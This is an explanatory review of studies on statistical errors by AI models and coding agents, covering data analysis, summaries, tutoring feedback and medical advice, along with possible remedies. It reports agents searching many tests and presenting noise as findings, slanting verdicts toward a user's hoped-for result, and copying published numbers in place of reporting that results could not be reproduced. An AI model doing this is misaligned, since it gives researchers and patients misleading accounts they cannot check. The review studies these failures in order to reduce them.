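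The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant it had no influence. Using only the options the agent had favoured, one could predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common one. When they later justified their choices, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options in the trial were always reasonable, so following the agent was never a mistake. Specialists might resist a suggestion based on a statistical misconception, but the trial did not test that. Even so, its results make human review look like a weaker safeguard than many researchers probably assume.

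### Searching through many comparisons

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski asked Claude Code whether a data set on the behaviour of 100 people contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared many pairs of variables and reported the strongest result as a finding: people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). It added a graph and a second test, in which people with no formal education reported nearly 2.5 times as many activities as people with undergraduate degrees (p = 0.007).

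The data were random numbers. Kucharski had simulated five demographic and six behavioural variables that had nothing to do with one another. The agent later put the number of tests it had run at about 25. In 25 tests of pure noise, one would expect:

- 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 results with a p-value below 0.05
- 25 × 0.019 = 0.475 results with a p-value of 0.019 or less

If the 25 tests are independent, the chance of at least one result as strong as the agent's is 1 − 0.981²⁵, or 38%. Eleven variables form 55 pairs, and an agent that tested all of them would have a 65% chance of finding such a result. So the result was not surprising. A p-value of 0.019 has its usual meaning only if the researcher did not pick the test for its result, which is one of the "other assumptions" that Greenland and colleagues stress. The second test had the same problem, because the agent chose to compare the two most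 extreme groups after seeing the pattern.

Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many things the agent had compared. The agent applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of tests, got a corrected p-value of 0.475 and withdrew the finding. It could make the correction, but did so only after a user who already knew about the problem raised it. The withdrawal is not clear evidence of good judgement, since an agent that withdraws any finding a user questions would have done the same. Asking the same question about a real effect would show whether the agent was judging the evidence or just giving in to the user.

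In a fresh session with the same data, the agent reported new findings with equal confidence, including that women had 12.4 leisure activities a month and men 5.8, with p = 0.0001. The number of comparisons does not easily explain this result. Correcting for 55 tests would raise the p-value only to 0.0055, and it would take about 500 tests before chance had a 5% probability of producing a result this strong. The agent may have run far more tests than it mentioned or used a test that did not suit the data, or the result may have been a rare fluke.

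The agent also reported that screen time correlated with fewer steps among people aged 18 to 30 (r = −0.26) but with more steps among those over 70 (r = +0.17). It gave no p-values for these correlations. If each of the four age groups had about 25 people, neither correlation would differ significantly from zero or from the other. The agent nevertheless explained the difference by suggesting that screen use in old age may be a sign of general engagement, and it drew a lesson for public health campaigns.

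Kucharski's trial is a single anecdote, but larger studies have found agents searching in the same way. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents redid an existing analysis, and the p-values they reported bunched just below 0.05. Most of this bunching came from departures from the original analysis, such as a different measure of employment. The agents favoured methods that seemed sensible as well as results that were significant. Two AI reviewers rated up to 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound.

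These results are compatible. An analysis can be sound on its own and still mislead if the agent chose it from many others because of its result. A reviewer who sees only the final version cannot detect this.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code agents four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and recorded every statistical model they fitted. In the prompt, they assigned each agent one of two opposing beliefs but also told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

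Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing results. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had used the same data. The agents' gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as they saw their results. In one case, two agents found nearly the same small negative association and responded differently, though either response would look normal in a published paper. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took the association as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and then adjusted for them.

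The gap shrank but did not vanish when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real connection with people's attitudes. An agent choosing among 100 models would find, on average, about five significant results from noise alone. AI reviewers found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Human reviewers with doctoral training in statistics or related fields checked 40 of the reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 31 of those. Each run cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes, so a person who wanted a particular answer could keep trying.

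### Wording the verdict

An agent can also estimate an effect sensibly and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration question, which 73 teams of human researchers had studied earlier. They tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with three prompts, running each agent 20 times per prompt. One prompt was neutral. Another told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third told it to try various defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows in how many of the 20 runs the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

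| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| States a belief | 5 | 4 |
| Asks for results that fit the hypothesis | 18 | 5 |

The paper's main result, a shift from 10% to 90%, is therefore correct for Claude Code but does not apply to Codex. Its confidence intervals for these percentages are −4.4% to 24.4% and 75.6% to 104.4%, although a share of runs cannot be below 0% or above 100%. A method better suited to small samples gives about 3% to 30% and 70% to 97%. These intervals are still far apart, so the shift is not due to chance.

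Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. On average, 18.7% of the estimates in a run were significantly negative with the neutral prompt, compared with 26.0% with a request for results that fitted the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues call the estimates "essentially unchanged" because the confidence intervals overlap. The data don't support so strong a claim, since 20 runs could easily miss a modest change and overlapping intervals do not show that two values are equal. But a rise of seven percentage points could hardly justify 16 extra verdicts in favour.

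The step from estimates to verdicts is less clear. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six effects had to be negative and significant. With the third prompt, only eight did. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agent mostly avoided setting a rule rather than relaxing one. Their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. At most 12 of the third prompt's 18 favourable verdicts can have come from runs without a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also ended in support, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt.

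Some of the agent's reasoning also appears in human papers. In one run, the agent adopted a new rule after seeing the results, on the grounds that 16 of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction. All 18 effects came from the same data, so they are not independent confirmations.

Stating a belief made little difference in this experiment but changed the results a good deal in Miao and colleagues' study. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one result each agent chose to report. That average can stay the same even when an agent chooses a different result to report. The agents also ran on different models, which may explain some of the contrast.

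### What the user hopes to find

A user can get a slanted analysis without asking for selective reporting. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, simulated prices at 50 hospitals, some of which had merged. The merger raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and not at all in three others, so the average increase was about 4% by the end of the period. Fourteen models analysed the data for a user who wanted to determine the effect, to show that prices had risen, or to show that they had not.

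Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models when the prompt was neutral. They also reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Allen and Peterson conclude that more capable models tend to be more easily swayed. To measure how much a model yields, they calculate this for each department and take the average:

(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

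This formula may exaggerate the pattern. In the three departments where nothing happened, an accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero. If that estimate falls from 0.2% to zero, the model gets the same score as one whose estimate fell from 8% to zero, so a trivial change can make an accurate model look very compliant. In the averages of overall effects, Allen and Peterson also count a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. A model that calculated a 2% rise and then dismissed it would seem to have lowered its estimate to zero, although only its verdict had changed.

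The evidence that the user's wishes have an effect is stronger than the evidence linking that effect to ability. The accurate models' overall estimates fell, and so did their scores on a separate nine-point scale for methods and results. The same pattern appeared when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, tested agents under stronger pressure in 640 sessions on four published papers with null or near-null results. The agents generally kept to standard analyses and refused open requests to p-hack, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. But they searched for larger effects when a prompt made the search look legitimate. Miao and colleagues describe a similar pattern in two earlier studies, in which a hint about the desired direction changed the results only modestly. Refusals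 therefore protect against users who openly ask for misconduct, but offer less protection to a researcher who asks in good faith for the version that "works best".

The same problem can arise when a researcher uses an agent to check published work. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Claude Code got 93.4% right and Codex 62.1%. Ten of the results had missing data or code, so the right answer was that they could not be reproduced. The table shows how often the agents recognized this over three runs.

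| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 100% | 100% |
| Also the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the paper, and a prompt to match its results | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents failed, they tended to copy the expected number from the paper. A researcher who relied on them would think an independent check had confirmed the result.

Alizadeh and colleagues report that the prompt reduced Claude Code's accuracy from 100% to 70%, but the 100% comes from runs without the paper. With the paper, Claude Code gave 19 right answers out of 30 when it didn't get the prompt and 21 when it did, so its accuracy fell because of the paper, not the prompt. The prompt did seem to lower Codex's accuracy, from 27 right answers to 18.

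### Summaries that claim too much

Many people read about research only in summaries. A study might report that a drug "reduced pain in the 80 patients who took it", and a summary might turn this into "the drug reduces pain". Changing the tense and leaving out the patients makes one result sound like a general truth. Readers lose the information they need to judge how far the result applies, even though no number is wrong.

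*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

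The researchers also compared models' summaries with summaries by people, and describe the models' as nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalizations. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 4.85, which differs from a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralized, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply 35% for the models, or 3.5 times the human rate. The difference is still large. But a broader claim can still be true, since a summary may leave out a limit that has no bearing on the result.

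### Feedback on students' answers

In a large statistics course, teachers seldom have time to comment on each student's work, so a model's feedback may be the only feedback students get. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 comments that GPT-4 wrote on a practice exam at the University of Munich in January 2024. The model had the teachers' solutions, yet 167 of its comments (7%) contained an error.

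The errors were concentrated where students most needed help. The counts work out to errors in 11% of the comments on wrong answers, compared with less than 3% of those on right answers. These were some of the most common:

| Error | Comments |
|---|---|
| Used the wrong table to explain quartiles | 34 |
| Treated a yes-or-no variable, whether a household has children, as the number of children | 30 |
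| Showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic and explained another | 14 |
| Rejected "0.3021 euros" because the solution gave 30 cents | 10 |
| Confused ordered categories with unordered ones | 8 |

A student who wrote 0.3021 euros will probably see that the model's comment is pedantic. The error about children is more harmful. The number is the difference in holiday spending between households with and without children, but a student who trusts the comment will read it as the effect of each additional child. Nothing in the comment's wording would raise suspicion. In a survey after the exam, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as useful, but these ratings don't show whether it was correct.

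The study shows little about how well models teach the ideas that people most often misunderstand. The exam covered averages, spread, graphs, correlation and regression, but not p-values or confidence intervals. Several errors also came from mishandled instructions, not from a wrong idea about statistics. The researchers counted anything that might confuse a first-year student as an error, so a more lenient grader would have found fewer.

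GPT-4 is also an old model. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had become clearly weaker. The 7% is therefore probably too high for current models, although some findings persisted and three grew stronger, including models' tendency to praise what the user prefers.

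Accurate feedback also does not guarantee that students learn. No published trial seems to have measured students' statistical misconceptions before and after tutoring by a model. Such a trial could give CAOS, the test for introductory courses, to one group tutored by a model and another that is not. It would have to report each misconception separately, because a total score can hide that a misconception has become more common, as it did in delMas and colleagues' study of ordinary courses.

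### From models' text back into training text

Some of what models write now ends up online, where developers may collect it to train later models. A model could therefore learn a statistical error from human writing, repeat it in new papers and web pages, and pass it on to models trained on that text.

The toy example of p-value definitions shows how this could make an error more common if it is already in the majority. With 60% of the definitions in the training text wrong, a model writing at a temperature of 0.5 gave the wrong one 69% of the time. If each model's output became the entire training text for the next, the share would rise to 84% and then 96%. But if only 40% of the original definitions were wrong, the same process would reduce the share to 31%, 16% and then 4%.

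Real training text mixes human and model writing, and post-training changes what a model writes. Whether an error becomes more or less common depends on whether models make it more or less often than the people whose writing they replace. Training on model text could well reduce errors in definitions, since most of the psychology textbooks that Cassidy and colleagues examined explain significance wrongly, while models reject most false statements about it when asked. The risk seems greater for habits that nobody asks about, such as writing "no effect" after a non-significant result.

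Models produce enough research text to matter. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes an analysis of 651 papers that AI agents wrote without human guidance in one project. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), reviewers found integrity problems in 114 of 135 other papers by agents, though that count was not specifically about statistics.

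No study seems to have shown that model-written text has made statistical errors more common in a training collection, or that a later model repeats them more often as a result. Murphy and colleagues counted psychology articles that treat a non-significant result as "no effect", but their count ends in 2021, before chat assistants were in wide use. Repeating the count on recent articles would show whether the habit has spread since then, and comparing authors who used a model with those who did not would help to show whether models contributed.

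## What can go wrong in medical advice?

A model's wrong or incomplete statistical answer can harm a patient only if someone believes it and that belief changes the patient's care. Most studies measure only the model's answer, though a few measure what readers understood or decided. None of the studies discussed here followed patients to find out whether such an error had injured anyone.

### A positive scan for a broken wrist

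Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, gave 142 surgeons a set of short cases. In one, a patient has wrist pain after a fall. From the examination, the surgeon puts the chance of a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, at 5%. A CT scan then shows a possible fracture. The hospital's scans detect 85% of scaphoid fractures and clear 75% of wrists that don't have one. For 100 such patients, the average results are:

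| | Positive scan | Negative scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 5 |
| No fracture | 23.75 | 71.25 | 95 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Of the 28 patients with a positive scan, 4.25 have a fracture, so the chance of a fracture is about 15%. If surgeons treated all 28, they would treat about four people with a fracture and 24 without one. Those 24 would have their wrists immobilized unnecessarily and might have more scans. A model that used the scan's sensitivity as the patient's chance of a fracture would output 85%.

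Treating all 28 may be reasonable, because an untreated fracture may do more harm than a needless cast. There are 5.6 needless treatments for each needed one, so treating everyone makes sense if an untreated fracture is more than 5.6 times as bad as a needless cast. A surgeon who wrongly believes the chance of a fracture is 85% would find the decision easier than it is, and would choose the cast even if an untreated fracture were only a fifth as bad as a needless cast.

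The surgeons chose among four ways of interpreting the scan:

| Answer (shortened) | Surgeons |
|---|---|
| Trust the scan over the clinical impression | 11% |
| Consider both, but rely more on the scan | 24% |
| Combine both; the scan makes a fracture more likely but not certain | 54% |
| The probability is still only about 15% | 11% |

Parisien and colleagues count only the last answer as fully correct, but the third is also true, and surgeons who chose it could have had almost any probability in mind. The 35% who relied mainly on the scan are better evidence of base-rate neglect. But they did not say how they would treat the patient, so the survey does not show how many needless casts they would apply.

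Base-rate neglect can also leave a patient untreated. In another case, a surgeon is 99% sure that bone in an open fracture has died, but a test that is 95% accurate for both dead and living bone comes back negative. Of 1,000 such patients, 990 have dead bone. The test misses about 50 of them and correctly clears 9 or 10 of the other 10, so 84% of patients with a negative test have dead bone. Only 28% of the surgeons called the probability high, while 22% called it low or said that dead bone was unlikely.

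Most of the participants were academic surgeons with more than 15 years in practice, and Parisien and colleagues suspect that other surgeons would do worse. No language model took the survey. Judging by GPT-4's results described earlier, a model might well correct a surgeon who relied too much on the scan if a question stated all the numbers, but could make the same mistake if the question only described the patient.

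### "Half the risk"

Suppose that screening lowers deaths from a disease from 2 in 1,000 people to 1 in 1,000. The relative reduction is 50%, so one could truthfully write in a leaflet that screening halves the risk. The absolute reduction is 1 in 1,000, so 1,000 people have to be screened to prevent one death. If deaths fell from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000, the relative reduction would still be 50%, but only ten people would have to be screened to prevent one death. Someone who hears only "half the risk" can't tell which of these situations applies.

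Advice is especially misleading when it describes benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones. Suppose a screening test lowers deaths from 2 to 1 in 1,000 people and raises serious complications from 1 to 2 in 1,000. The two changes are equally large, but a leaflet could say that screening "halves the risk of death" and causes "only one extra complication per 1,000 people".

Leaving out the size of a risk can also cause needless alarm. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gives the example of processed meat, which the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified as a carcinogen in 2015. The classification was about whether processed meat can cause cancer, but many people thought it was about how much the meat raises their risk.

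### Answers about cancer screening

Most people who attend cancer screening do not have cancer, so they need to know how often it gives false positives. They also need to know about overdiagnosis, which is when screening finds a cancer that would never have harmed them.

In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots provide evidence-based health information. They wrote 18 questions about mammography and 18 about the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, with wording that ranged from vague (such as a question about the advantage of screening) to expert (such as one about its absolute effect). They asked GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large each question 20 times and scored the answers with two checklists. Even with expert questions, the answers from GPT-3.5 and Gemini earned less than half of the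 possible points, while Mistral's scored somewhat higher.

The researchers also asked 300 members of the public to find out about breast or prostate cancer screening from one of these models. Their questions were typically seven words long. Participants given no guidance received answers that earned about 17% of the points on one checklist and 13% on the other. Scores rose moderately when participants got a one-line reminder to ask about options, advantages, risks and how likely each was, so the short questions were part of the problem.

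Answers lost points mostly for what they left out, so these percentages do not mean that more than 80% of what the models wrote was false. The checklist that gave 13% focuses on specific tests, but the participants had been told to ask about screening in general, and this mismatch affected 18 of its 27 points. The other checklist was designed for websites and brochures, and includes criteria such as naming the authors and using suitable graphics. The published totals combine all the criteria, so they don't show how often the models left out absolute risks or false-positive rates in particular.

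Nickel, Ayre and colleagues report a more favourable result in *Are AI chatbots concordant with evidence-based cancer screening recommendations?* In March 2024 they asked GPT-3.5 seven questions about the benefits and harms of breast and prostate screening. Experts compared the answers with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on preventive medicine. The answers agreed completely with the recommendations on 43 of 60 points. All seven answers mentioned false positives and overdiagnosis, and the experts judged both accounts fully correct in every answer except the one about breast screening at age 75.

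GPT-3.5 did worse on the benefits of prostate screening. None of its three answers included the Task Force's information on the deaths that screening prevents or the reduction in cancers that spread. A man who relied on these answers could have turned down screening without learning how it might help him.

The two studies' results differ partly because of the questions. Nickel and colleagues asked directly about benefits and harms, which probably few of the public's seven-word questions did. They also gave credit for mentioning a harm, while Rebitschek and colleagues gave full marks for explaining a positive result only if the answer included the probability that the person has the disease. "Screening can produce false positives" would meet the first standard but not the second. It is true, but a woman with a positive mammogram can't learn from it whether her chance of having cancer is 8%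 or 80%. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

A model may have the right number and still describe it badly. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about cancer, floods and other events. For each prediction, the models chose one of seven terms for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. They usually chose the same words for the same prediction, but the words matched the numbers poorly, especially for certainty.

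The score measures whether a model uses stronger words for higher numbers, so the result does not mean that the models called a 5% risk "likely". Models also lose points if they leave some of the terms unused, which makes the certainty task rather artificial. For an event with a probability near 50%, the standard deviation of the predictions ranged only from about 2 to 7 percentage points. A model could reasonably call all of these predictions "highly certain", but would lose points for it.

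### Spin in reports of trials

Spin is wording that makes a treatment look better than a trial's results justify. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite an estimate that it appears in about 60% of abstracts of trials whose main result was not significant. They tested whether spin misleads language models, using 30 abstracts from a 2014 study that had tested doctors and researchers. Each abstract oversold the treatment in a cancer trial that found no significant effect on its main outcomes. The 2014 team had also written a version of each abstract without spin and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A".

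The 22 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several models specialized in medicine. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 points for the human experts in the earlier experiment. It affected every model more strongly than it affected the experts.

When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even the models that detected spin more than 80% of the time were more affected by it than the experts were. When the prompt told the models to check for spin before rating the treatment, the average difference fell to 1.14 points.

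The comparison is flawed because some of the abstracts without spin contain a misconception of their own. In one trial, breast cancer progressed 8% more slowly with treatment A than with the standard drug, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% slower to 14% faster. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective", which the data do not establish. The rewritten version concluded that it "was not more effective", which treats a non-significant result as proof of no benefit. Part of the 3.38 points may therefore come from rewritten abstracts that were too negative.

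The paired abstracts also don't always report the same results. In a trial of a method for detecting abnormal cells in the cervix, the version with spin gave detection rates of 14.4% and 11.4% among women with mildly abnormal tests. The version without spin gave the rates for all the women, 21.8% and 19.9%. GPT-4o Mini rated the first 7 and the second 3. Careful readers who each saw only one of these abstracts might also rate the first somewhat higher. These flaws don't explain why spin affected models nearly five times as much as experts, since the experts judged the same pairs. But models may use more of a ten-point scale than people do, so a gap of that size in ratings need not mean an equal gap in treatment decisions.

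Yun and colleagues ran a second test, without a human comparison, on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin. The average difference was smaller, at 1.99 points, but the result suggests that the problem extends beyond cancer trials.

Spin also remained when the models rewrote the cancer abstracts in plain language for a reader with a ten-year-old's education. Three models rated the treatments from these summaries. Their ratings were higher when the original abstract contained spin, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B. No patients or other lay readers rated the summaries, so this result does not show how many people they would mislead. It is unclear whether the summaries increased the spin or only repeated it.

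### What people understand and decide

Models can make medical documents easier to understand. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, 341 adults and 791 medical and nursing students read either a conventional hospital discharge letter or one that GPT-4 had written to be accessible. They then answered questions about the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. The adults' median score was 4 with GPT-4's letter and 2 with the conventional one, and the students' medians were 4 and 3. The researchers assigned the letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, which is not truly random but is unlikely to explain such a difference. A person trying to write an accessible letter might have done as well as GPT-4.

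The benefit was much smaller in a randomized trial of brain scan reports. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed 803 people either a radiologist's report or ChatGPT 5.2's simplified version. Readers of the simplified report averaged 5.78 out of 7 on a quiz about it, compared with 5.61 for readers of the original. The p-value was 0.007, but the difference is only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The invented cholesterol drug in Eisenhut and colleagues' study had an effect of the same size, which most medical students took to be clinically relevant. The simplified report did not change how anxious people felt.

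The trial may understate how much simplification can help, because most of the participants had a university degree and understood the original well. But it did test their understanding directly, with a quiz. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a systematic review, warns that participants in the studies it covers rated their own understanding of a report, which may differ from their actual understanding.

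Understanding a document is also easier than deciding what to do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked them to name possible conditions and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

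When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. These people were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and worse at naming a condition.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many users left it out of their final answers. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

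The participants imagined having an illness and interpreted symptoms, not test results. No published study seems to have measured what people decide after asking a model what a positive test means. Still, the large gap between the models' answers and the users' decisions makes it risky to infer users' decisions from models' answers. A patient may ignore a correct explanation of a false positive or leave out the base rate that the model needs. A model can also answer accurately without correcting the false belief behind the question, as with the cancer patients' questions discussed earlier.

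Doctors don't always benefit from a model's advice either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than those without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. A surgeon who tends to disregard models would gain little from one that correctly put the chance of a scaphoid fracture at 15%, but would also be less likely to follow one that wrongly put it at 85%.

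Researchers would have to study real consultations to learn how often either of these happens. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya that randomly assigned clinical officers, who lead the consultations there, to work with or without a language model's support. Such a trial can measure whether patients fare better or worse overall, but tracing an injury to a statistical error would also require a record of how the model and the clinician interpreted each test result.

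## What reduces the errors?

Users can apply the easiest remedies themselves, but these mostly help people who already suspect that something is wrong. Models judged false statements more accurately when they received them one at a time and when the prompt mentioned significance testing. Someone who believes that p = 0.03 means a 97% chance of success has no reason to ask whether it does. Pasting expert advice into the prompt can also backfire, as the American Statistical Association's principles did in the test of twelve models.

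### Asking without a hint

Users can leave their own view out of a question and ask, for example, "What does p = 0.03 tell me about this drug?" This should prevent some errors, since models' scores fell by 11% when Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to their probability problems as the user's opinion. But models also make errors when the user gives no opinion. McShane and colleagues gave none in their questions about drugs A and B, and most of the models still switched their prediction when the p-value crossed 0.05.

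Stating the base rate also helps, if the user knows it. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tosses of a biased coin. The models' errors came mainly from poor starting assumptions about the coin rather than faulty updating, and enough examples in the prompt corrected the errors.

More examples do more to correct a bad starting estimate. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, but a model starts as if it had seen ten tosses, seven of them heads. After 20 real tosses with 6 heads, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 13 out of 30, or 43%. After 100 tosses with 30 heads, it gives 37 out of 110, or 34%. A patient with one positive test provides far less evidence than 100 tosses, so a bad starting estimate will largely remain. This happened when GPT-4 and o1-preview put the chance of pneumonia at about 70% before any test.

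Coin tosses may be an easy case. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that, without reasoning, models of several families and release years did not update their probabilities accurately in either of two test environments. With reasoning, recent models came close to the correct probabilities in one environment, 20Q. Switching on reasoning is probably the most useful thing a user can do for a question that needs Bayes' rule, though it did not stop o3-mini from treating 0.05 as a dividing line.

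### Asking for counts

People find Bayes' rule much easier to use with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases instead of percentages. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, cites a study in which children in fourth to sixth grade could not solve Bayes' rule problems stated as probabilities. When the problems used counts, the sixth graders did as well as adults given probabilities.

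Araya gave models a puzzle adapted from a colouring book to test whether they use counts. A girl has left a card in one of three books, and only book 3 is next to the cat. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat says, "It is not next to me." The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time otherwise. Where is the card most likely to be?

Take 100 plastic blocks, one for each time the girl hides the card:

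- Put 90 blocks next to the cat. The cat lies about 20% of these, so paint 18 red for "not next to me".
- Put the other 10 blocks further away. The cat lies about one and tells the truth about nine, so paint 9 red.

There are now 27 red blocks, and 18 of them are next to the cat. The probability that the card is in book 3 is therefore 18/27, or 67%, so the cat is probably lying. The cat's statement is evidence, since it lowers the probability from 90%, but it isn't strong enough to outweigh the base rate.

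In February 2025, Araya gave the puzzle to three models that write out their reasoning. Each later prompt kept the earlier instructions and added one more.

| Added to the prompt | Gemini Flash 2.0 | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right book in one run, wrong in another; bad reasoning in both | Wrong book | Right book, using Bayes' rule |
| Use natural frequencies | Right book, wrong argument | Right book, 180 of 270 cases | Right book, but a probability of 50% |
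| Count 100 plastic blocks | Right book, but left out the 9 | Right book, 18 of 27 | Right book, 18 of 27 |
| Colour the blocks and explain to a 12-year-old | Right book, but left out the 9 | Right book, correct count | Right book, correct count, wrong colours |

No model used counts unless asked. DeepSeek kept returning to percentages and Bayes' rule even after being asked, and it wrote 8,457 words in response to the last prompt. Araya compares this to a phobia and suggests that models learn from experts' polished texts, which leave out the informal methods people use to reach an answer.

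The choice of book is a poor measure of whether counts help. Every prompt included the question "If I have painted 'book 3', is my answer correct?", so a model could pass by agreeing with the user. A model could also pass by ignoring the cat and relying on the 90%, as Gemini did in its successful first run. The calculations are better evidence. They were right in one of four runs without a hint and in five of nine with one, but that is too few runs to show an improvement, and the models are old.

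Bayes' rule is also a valid method, so a model that uses it instead of counts has made no error. The advantage of counts is that a reader can check them. Someone who sees "18 blocks" rather than just "67%" doesn't have to take the answer on trust and can ask how many red blocks there are in total, a number Gemini left out.

### Taking decisions away from the model

Developers who build on a model can prevent arithmetic slips by making it calculate in code instead of predicting the digits. A program could also recheck the figures a source reports, and would have rejected the impossibly narrow confidence interval that two Claude models praised. But code doesn't determine which analysis to run or what the result means. Kucharski's coding agent ran real statistical tests on random numbers and still reported a finding.

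A tool can also set the analysis and the rule for reaching a verdict before the agent sees any results. The tool has to enforce the rule, because an agent that writes its own rule may still reach the verdict the user wants, as Claude Code usually did in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment.

The rule "report an effect if p is below 0.05, otherwise report no effect" would stop an agent from changing its standard, but would also make it wrongly sort every result into "effect" or "no effect". A better rule makes the agent report the estimate with its confidence interval, and lets it write "no important difference" only if the whole interval lies within limits set in advance, such as 2 percentage points either way. In the trial of drugs A and B, the interval runs from about 0 to 16 points whether the p-value is 0.049 or 0.051, so the agent would have to describe both results in almost the same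 words and could not call either one "no difference".

Fixing only part of the plan leaves room for bias. When Miao and colleagues repeated their experiment with the quantity to be estimated fixed in advance, agents with opposing beliefs still reported different results. The agents could still choose, for example, which countries to include and what to adjust for.

Another approach is to run many analyses and show where the reported one falls among them. Miao and colleagues propose a measure for this, the m-value. For a reported result t:

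m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share of analyses with a result ≥ t)

If 30 of 1,000 acceptable analyses give an effect at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is 0.06. Unlike a p-value, which measures how unusual the data would be under one analysis, an m-value measures how unusual the result is among different analyses of the same data.

To estimate m-values for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues had agents with favourable, hostile and neutral beliefs produce over 6,000 analyses, and kept the 4,392 that passed an AI review. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so the choice of analysis mattered more than sampling error. The exercise cost about $100.

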